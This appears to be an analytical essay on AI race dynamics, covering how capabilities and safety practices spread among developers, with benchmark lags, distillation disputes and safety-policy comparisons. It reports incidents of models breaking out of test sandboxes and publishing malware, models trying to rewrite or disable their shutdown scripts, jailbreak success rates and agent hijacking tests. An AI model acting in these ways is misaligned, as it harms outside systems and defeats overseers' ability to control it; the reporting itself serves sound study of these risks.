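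Both incidents happened before any developer had won the race as the race model defines winning, and the main AI model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers. The victims were not using the models, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful supplier. The every-developer rule describes this situation. The UK test adds a complication that Jensen and colleagues leave out, because a company's model was the source of the danger but someone else created the conditions that allowed it. A developer's chance of safety can therefore depend on everyone it gives early access to.

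Anthropic is part of this pattern despite its reputation for caution. In September 2026 it described four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another involved an internal research model. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that its models could misbehave this badly. It found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which suggests that testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use.

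Later tests do not show that Anthropic's models are consistently less safe than its rivals'. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver an attack to someone outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for three newer Anthropic models were 1% or less, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 never did it.

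The low rates for the newer Anthropic models may reflect better training, but those models were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret too. The rates also vary greatly with the test. When Anthropic replicated one of its incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% for attempted attacks in the UK simulations. Nobody can yet replace the 0.9 and 0.5 in the example with measured values for real companies.

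None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that developers can lose control of models well before the end of the race, and that the conditions necessary for this are not unusual. Järviniemi and colleagues also mention incidents involving models from Meta and Google. A defender of the winner-only rule could still say that disastrous loss of control will become possible only near the end of the race, when few developers are left in it, and the incidents cannot rule that out.

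The OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents also give reason to doubt that failures are independent. All of them arose in tests of hacking ability, where the testers had told the models to attack something, and the same outside partner had built all four of the tests that went wrong at Anthropic. Shared causes make failures more likely to happen together, so multiplying separate probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one failure. But they also mean that a company cannot assume its own models are safe just because a failure happened at a competitor.

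### A race with both kinds of danger

The two rules can apply one after the other. Every developer can cause a disaster while building and testing its models, and the winner can cause another once it has very powerful AI. The chance of a safe outcome is then the product of every developer's chance of getting through the race safely, multiplied by the average chance that the winner avoids a disaster afterward, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

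Suppose the careful developer has a 0.99 chance of avoiding disaster during the race and the careless one has a 0.95 chance. As before, the chance of safety afterwards is 0.9 if the careful developer wins and 0.5 if the careless one does. With even odds of winning, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.66. If the careful developer's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.77.

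The benefit of the careful developer's lead disappears if the careless developer reacts by rushing its tests enough to lower its chance of getting through the race from 0.95 to about 0.81. A smaller drop would leave some of the benefit. The benefit also shrinks if the careful developer has to take more risks in its own testing to get ahead. Its managers can estimate this added risk from their own records, but to estimate the rival's reaction they need to know how the rival tests models that it may never release.

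## How quickly capability gains reach competitors

To estimate how an advance will change the frontier-wide ratio, A's managers have to guess how much of the capability gain rivals will copy, and how soon. Rivals can read about the method, hire someone who knows it, train on the outputs of A's model, or start from an open-weight model that already has the ability. They can also work out the method themselves once A has shown it is possible. Companies often do several of these at once.

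### Published research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as published safety research and became a standard part of making commercial chatbots. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* as a way to train AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict the person's choices, and the system practises until that model scores it highly. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

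OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later. Anthropic published its own version of the method in April 2022, and Meta described another in July 2023, when it released the weights of its Llama 2 models.

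The original RLHF paper had been public for five years when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Competitors then saw how many people wanted a product built with the method. RLHF therefore spread partly through published research and partly through competition, because ChatGPT's success gave other developers much of their reason to adopt it.

By then some people in AI safety thought the research had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its behaviour and train it towards behaviour they rate highly. This can fail when people cannot tell what a system is doing, or when the system behaves well only until it can get away with something worse. But researchers needed a working version of the simple method to study those problems.

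Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' income, and they would have developed it anyway as it became more important. If safety researchers had held it back, he thought, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

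Critics pointed out that after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and Google hurried to release its own chatbot. They also used one of Christiano's arguments against him, saying that if companies had such good commercial reasons to develop the method, safety researchers didn't need to do it for them. They argued that a later start would have left more time for other safety work. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

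The InstructGPT results give each side some support. Human judges rated a model trained only on example answers well above GPT-3, and they rated models also trained with human feedback (RLHF) higher still. If Christiano is right that a slightly worse chatbot would have set off the same race, RLHF made little difference to when the race began. The critics are right only if the added quality from RLHF mattered a great deal to customers and investors, which is plausible but hard to show.

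### Rediscovery

Frontier developers now publish much less about how they train their models, so rivals often have to reconstruct a method from hints. Knowing that the method works helps a lot, because a company can then spend heavily on one approach with less fear that it leads nowhere. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes matched soon after Roger Bannister set it. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite having little public information.

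GPT-3's capabilities took longer to reach competitors. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Ben Cottier (2022) traced how other developers caught up. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not announce it until December 2021. In May 2022, about two years after the paper, Meta released OPT-175B in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, and gave outside researchers access to the weights. Cottier concluded that, even with the paper available, the main obstacle for other developers was access to enough computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the necessary skills.

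The next big capability gain spread faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The general direction was already public. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they answer.

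OpenAI's announcement said that o1 had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It also included several complete examples of the model's reasoning. These details were valuable, but OpenAI did not publish the training method, the data or the model's size. Users saw only summaries of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text.

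The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November, and on 20 January 2025 it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper explaining how the model was made. In one experiment, DeepSeek rewarded an ordinary pretrained model only for giving correct answers in the required format, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. It had also tried, without much success, rewarding individual steps and searching through many possible lines of reasoning, two techniques that outsiders suspected OpenAI of using.

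So DeepSeek seems to have found its own way to a result that OpenAI had shown was possible. It may also have used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Once the R1 paper was out, other companies could read the method instead of having to rediscover it.

How long R1 took to catch up with o1 depends on what counts as catching up. In Raschka's comparison, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, exactly the time since the o1 preview. But Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on a combined measure of that period's benchmarks. By that measure, an improved R1 closed the gap only in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

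### Staff who change employer

Papers seldom explain which experiments failed, or how to keep thousands of chips working together through a long training run. People who have done the work know these things and can use that knowledge at their next job without taking any documents. In California, where several frontier developers are based, the law voids most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

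Anthropic, for example, did not have to learn from scratch how to build a large language model. Its founders in 2021 included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led OpenAI's best-known study of how language models improve with scale. Dario Amodei was an author of the original RLHF paper. The company still needed investors and a great deal of computing power, but it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022.

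Staff also move to the leading companies. Epoch AI notes that some researchers left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but that others go the opposite way, especially from universities to rich companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Recruitment therefore probably spreads methods quickly among the richest companies and is less help to companies trying to catch up.

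### Distillation

A company that cannot find out how a rival trained its model can still distil that model by training its own on the rival model's answers. The rival has already paid for the reinforcement learning that made those answers good.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, by using its outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems. After distillation, the largest of these Qwen models scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. A small model can therefore gain a lot from a strong teacher, but the amount depends on the small model's size.

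Epoch AI estimates that distillation can let a company get close to a rival's general performance with several times less computing power, though it doubts the saving is as much as tenfold. The saving can be far larger if the company only targets a narrow set of tests, but the resulting model may do poorly on other tasks. Distillation also cannot easily replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of tasks will probably still have to build practice tasks and do much of this training itself.

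Frontier developers say that rivals distil their models on a large scale without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI calculates that, if the accusation is accurate, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

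Accusations continued in the autumn. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a joint intervention by three US security agencies, a further complaint from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation. He also reports that Moonshot attributed the large improvement in Kimi K3 to original changes in the model's architecture and denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. 佘 adds that Moonshot released the stronger K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had tightened its defences, which he regards as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

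He is right about "entirely", because distillation cannot supply a new architecture or training algorithm. But a company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers, and answers it collected before the defences improved would still be useful afterwards. DeepSeek responded similarly about R1 in 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that the web pages in its training data might have contained some. The accusers have a commercial interest, but they also have the account records, so their figures for how much material rivals took are better evidence than their claims about how much it helped.

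### Open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can build on the model, study its architecture and use it to generate training data, without using the developer's service or having to reconstruct the model. The developer cannot take the release back. Sometimes the weights come out very soon after the product. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

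Computer hacking is the best-documented recent case of a dangerous ability reaching an open-weight model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders so they could find and fix weaknesses first. About five months later, Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the report's simulated tests, so the ability had spread much further than the restrictions on it.

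Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but others have tested the model too. The code for Firefox security fixes becomes public before users of the browser receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The ability became available to everyone when Zhipu released GLM-5.3, but the release does not show how Zhipu obtained it. Mythos Preview was not on general sale and would have been hard to distil directly, so Zhipu may have learned from other models or developed the ability itself. Open-weight models also help the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their own methods private but can read the papers and inspect the weights that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish.

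### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI works similarly with its own general index, but averages the lag over several months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* look only at hacking ability. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

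| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

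Estimates of the lag differ partly because companies catch up faster at some abilities than at others. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months at reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly, well above its average for general ability. A single figure for the whole frontier could therefore be too optimistic for one danger and too pessimistic for another.

Public test questions probably also shorten the measured lag. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which raises its score faster than its general ability. This is harder to do when the questions are private, which may be why open-weight models look about four months further behind on private questions.

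The lag also depends on the date it is measured. It falls sharply when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Amazon's Ergo was already 175 days behind on its release, so an observer who followed only American open-weight models would have found a much longer lag.

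The measured gap between models can depend on which index is used. Raschka's index put K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. On another Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

All of these studies measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that the follower has now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. If the leaders have just found a method that their rivals cannot afford, a company that is three months behind today could need a year to match them.

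Benchmark lags are also measured from the leader's release date, but the leader can have the capability long before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Similar scores also do not always mean similar usefulness. Kimi K3 may have outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models in a "state of perpetual catch-up".

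A three-month lag does not show how much longer Moonshot would have taken without Anthropic's advance, which is the most serious omission for the frontier-wide ratio. These studies also provide little evidence about Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, which have more money and computing power than the open-weight developers and may respond within weeks.

The price of a given ability is falling even faster than the lags might suggest. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a difficult science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months. That 750-fold drop is much faster than the average rate. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) also vary widely, from about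 3-fold a year on competition mathematics to about 25-fold on an easier set of problems.

These are costs of using a model, and better chips or smaller models can lower them even if no method passes from one company to another. Lower prices still bring the ability to customers who could not afford it before. They also make distillation cheaper, because a rival pays less for each answer it trains on.

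### Whether gains are becoming easier to copy

In a December essay, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises one of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later models.

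One could infer from Kaplan's essay, though Kaplan does not claim it, that capability gains are becoming easier to copy. A rival that wants more computing power has to buy chips and find electricity for them, whereas a researcher can sometimes explain a better algorithm in an afternoon. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues in general terms that if other companies can easily replicate algorithmic innovations, they will catch up soon after each breakthrough.

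MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. At 20-fold, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁴ next year, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. At 2-fold, it would still take 5 × 10²⁵, which is beyond the means of many developers.

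backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for slowing the spread of AI, since many proposed agreements depend on watching large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov answered that Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that even with the newest methods, another company would need about 10²⁶ to match the original Fable 5. That is roughly what 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

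There is also a good case against the inference itself. Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which use most of their computing power. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, which follow the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently does not save them most of the cost of research. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

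Some algorithms also help small developers much less than large ones. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a technique makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it studied to two innovations of this kind. One was the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and the other was a better way of dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training data. Both were published, so every company could read about them, but the companies with the most computing power gained the most.

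The leaders may also be getting better at keeping algorithms to themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. He has not seen the competitors' training data, but if he is right, at least some of Anthropic's methods have not spread. McCandlish also expects AI to do more of the algorithm research, which could help the company with the best private models pull further ahead.

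If copying had become much easier overall, the lag should have shrunk, but the evidence is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each new period of AI development, most recently 4.8 months for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's measure of the general lag averaged about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

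Competitors can be copying capability gains faster even when their lag stays the same. If developer A improves twice as fast as before and B and C stay four months behind, B and C are also improving twice as fast. They would then add twice as much capability to the frontier's total each year, and they would need twice as much new safety to keep their own ratios from falling.

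## Whether safety practices spread as capabilities do

Followers could get some of the safety they need by copying the leader, as they do with capabilities. But a company usually has much less reason to copy a safeguard than to copy a new ability.

Suppose developer B can copy another developer's new ability or its safeguard for $10 million each. The ability would bring B $50 million. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but only 5% of that harm would fall on B, so B would spend $10 million to save itself $2.5 million. Copying the safeguard would leave the world $40 million better off and B $7.5 million worse off. B would gain financially from copying it only if it cost less than $2.5 million, if customers would pay over $7.5 million more for a safer product, or if a law made skipping it as expensive as copying it.

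### Knowledge, commitments and conduct

Safety knowledge is the papers, tools and test results that a company can use to learn how to make its models safer. A safety commitment is a written policy stating what the company will do. Safety conduct is what the company actually does, especially before it releases a model. Any of these can spread without the others.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words describing how its models should behave, and lets anyone copy it for free. Anthropic has published a document with the same purpose, Claude's constitution, since May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found no detailed public document of this kind at the other seven, though Meta had promised one. Some of the seven may have private versions. Copying the Model Spec would save a company only the work of writing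 its own. The company would still have to train its models to follow the document, and outsiders could then point out every failure.

Companies also share safety knowledge privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not disclose which companies had shared what. Such exchanges may make members safer but do little for developers outside the group.

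### Frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies are probably the best evidence for Amodei's race to the top. In these policies, developers explain how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. Most set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them.

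METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit held by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, including all the leading American developers.

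METR compared the contents of the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
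| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The less common elements are mostly the ones that hurt a company's business more than they help it. A company gives up little by promising to update a document. Securing a model's weights can be expensive, but it protects the company's most valuable property. Halting development gives rivals time to catch up, and a thorough search for dangerous abilities costs money and may produce a reason to delay a product. One exception is safeguards for released models, which can be expensive but appear in every policy.

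METR counted which subjects each policy covers but did not measure how firmly the policy binds the company. For example, METR lists xAI's policy among the nine with conditions for halting a release, but the experts who graded xAI for the 2026 index found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Several other companies have since loosened their promises to halt, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do.

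### Whether Anthropic's example caused the spread

The dates are consistent with the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for researchers, and both had policies within eight months of Anthropic's. If candidates were telling the two companies that they preferred an employer with such a policy, as Amodei describes, one would expect both companies to respond quickly.

However, governments were asking for much the same thing. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit it was hosting in November. Government influence is even clearer in the next group of policies. The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their policies, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so that month. Competition for staff would not explain why all three published just as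 the deadline arrived.

The companies also had some of the same worries before any of them had a policy. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Each company could have adopted METR's idea because of those worries, even if no competitor had gone first.

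Anthropic's example probably led its two closest rivals to publish their policies sooner, while governments were responsible for most of the later ones. Its defenders can argue that the example may have influenced governments too, because officials can more easily ask for a policy once a company has shown that it can write one and stay in business. If it did, Anthropic deserves part of the credit even for policies that companies published to meet a government deadline.

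Some companies followed neither the example nor the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at Seoul but had published no policy two years later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and had no policy by June 2026 either. Their inaction suggests that the pressure Amodei describes is weak outside a small group of competitors. It does not refute his account of recruitment, because these companies are less likely than OpenAI to lose recruits to Anthropic.

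### How the companies compare in practice

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using company documents, news reports, safety test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts judged the companies against fixed standards, not against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the areas, with an A worth 4.0, a C worth 2.0 and an F worth 0.

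In the table, the safety frameworks grade mainly reflects written commitments. The risk assessment grade covers tests that the companies had carried out, and the current harms grade covers their models' results on safety tests and their record of real incidents.

| Company | Policy published by June 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
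| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ | D− | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | D− | F | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | 0.33 |

A published policy is not a reliable sign of good conduct. Zhipu and Alibaba had no such policy, but they did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which both had one. The experts credited Alibaba with unexpectedly good results on safety tests and with being more open than other Chinese developers about how its models misbehave.

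Some precautions had hardly spread even among the leaders. None of the nine developers had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

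If good practice were spreading quickly, the weaker companies' grades should have moved closer to Anthropic's. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's overall grade rose. Grades for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba stayed the same, while those for OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The expert panel was almost the same, but the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which may account for some of the change.

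The index measures openness better than it measures safety. The experts relied mainly on public information and could not verify what the companies told them, so a company that tests carefully in private would get a poor grade. Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, such as by answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Direct tests of the models avoid these problems.

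### Government tests of Chinese models

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the open-weight model, which Zhipu had released in June, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, then repeated them using whichever of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it never refused any of 10 longer, less obviously malicious tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

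GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

Given the difference in incentives, we would expect these mixed results. A business that lets an agent read its email could lose money if someone hijacks the agent, so it has a reason to choose a model that resists hijacking. By contrast, most victims of a biological attack would not be Zhipu's customers. But a more capable model may also be better at telling its user's instructions from an attacker's, in which case its resistance is partly a side effect of capability.

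CAISI tested the US models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Zhipu may use in its own service. Some of the difference between them may come from how Zhipu distributes the model rather than how carefully it trained it. People who download the model can also remove its built-in safeguards, so the results show only how it behaves before anyone does so.

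Later in July the British and American institutes tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or from trying to build exploits in a separate test. Within about a month, the strongest Chinese open-weight models had become considerably better at hacking, with no sign of better protection against this use.

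Chinese safeguards show signs of improvement over a longer period. NIST (2025), the agency that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US models. GLM-5.2's refusals look much better. But a different company made GLM-5.2, and CAISI tested it with a different set of requests, so we can't use these results to calculate how fast Chinese safeguards are improving.

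### DeepSeek's change of course

In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

In November DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test a model and could not change or veto the findings, an arrangement few developers have accepted. The tests led to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the findings. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the filters a provider would add, and 12% with them.

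About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published its first policy for managing severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the company will sort its unreleased models into three levels in each of these areas:

- A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model can go out after the ordinary safety assessment.
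- A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but not the closed frontier models, needs further risk analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- A model that matches or beats the closed frontier models also needs a written finding that the remaining risk is safely below the company's limits.

DeepSeek will test models without its external filters before releasing their weights, because those filters do not come with the download. It will also keep its testing teams independent of its release teams.

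The policy has weaknesses. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The lowest level also depends on what other companies have released, so whenever a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release more capable models without the extra checks. Several companies reasoning this way could gradually raise the level of danger together, even though each can reasonably argue that its own model adds little danger if people can already download a better one.

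DeepSeek's policy resembles the American ones, but its more direct source is a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, from which it took some of its risk categories. A careful American company's example may have mattered less here than local organisations that had already adapted the idea.

### Where safety has spread

Safety practices have spread most readily where they were easy to copy, where customers wanted them or where a law required them. Copying was easy for DeepSeek, which used existing risk categories, and for users of Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI gives away. CAISI used Inspect to build its own version of one of the hacking tests for GLM-5.2. A free tool saves an evaluator weeks of programming, but a company still has to pay for the computing power and delay a release if the results are bad.

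Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread largely because it made chatbots more useful, and resistance to hijacking may be spreading for a similar reason. CAISI and UK AISI worked with several frontier developers and the security company Gray Swan on a large public competition to find attacks on AI agents, and published what they learned. Developers can take part in such work without hurting their business, since customers will give agents more to do if they trust the agents with their data.

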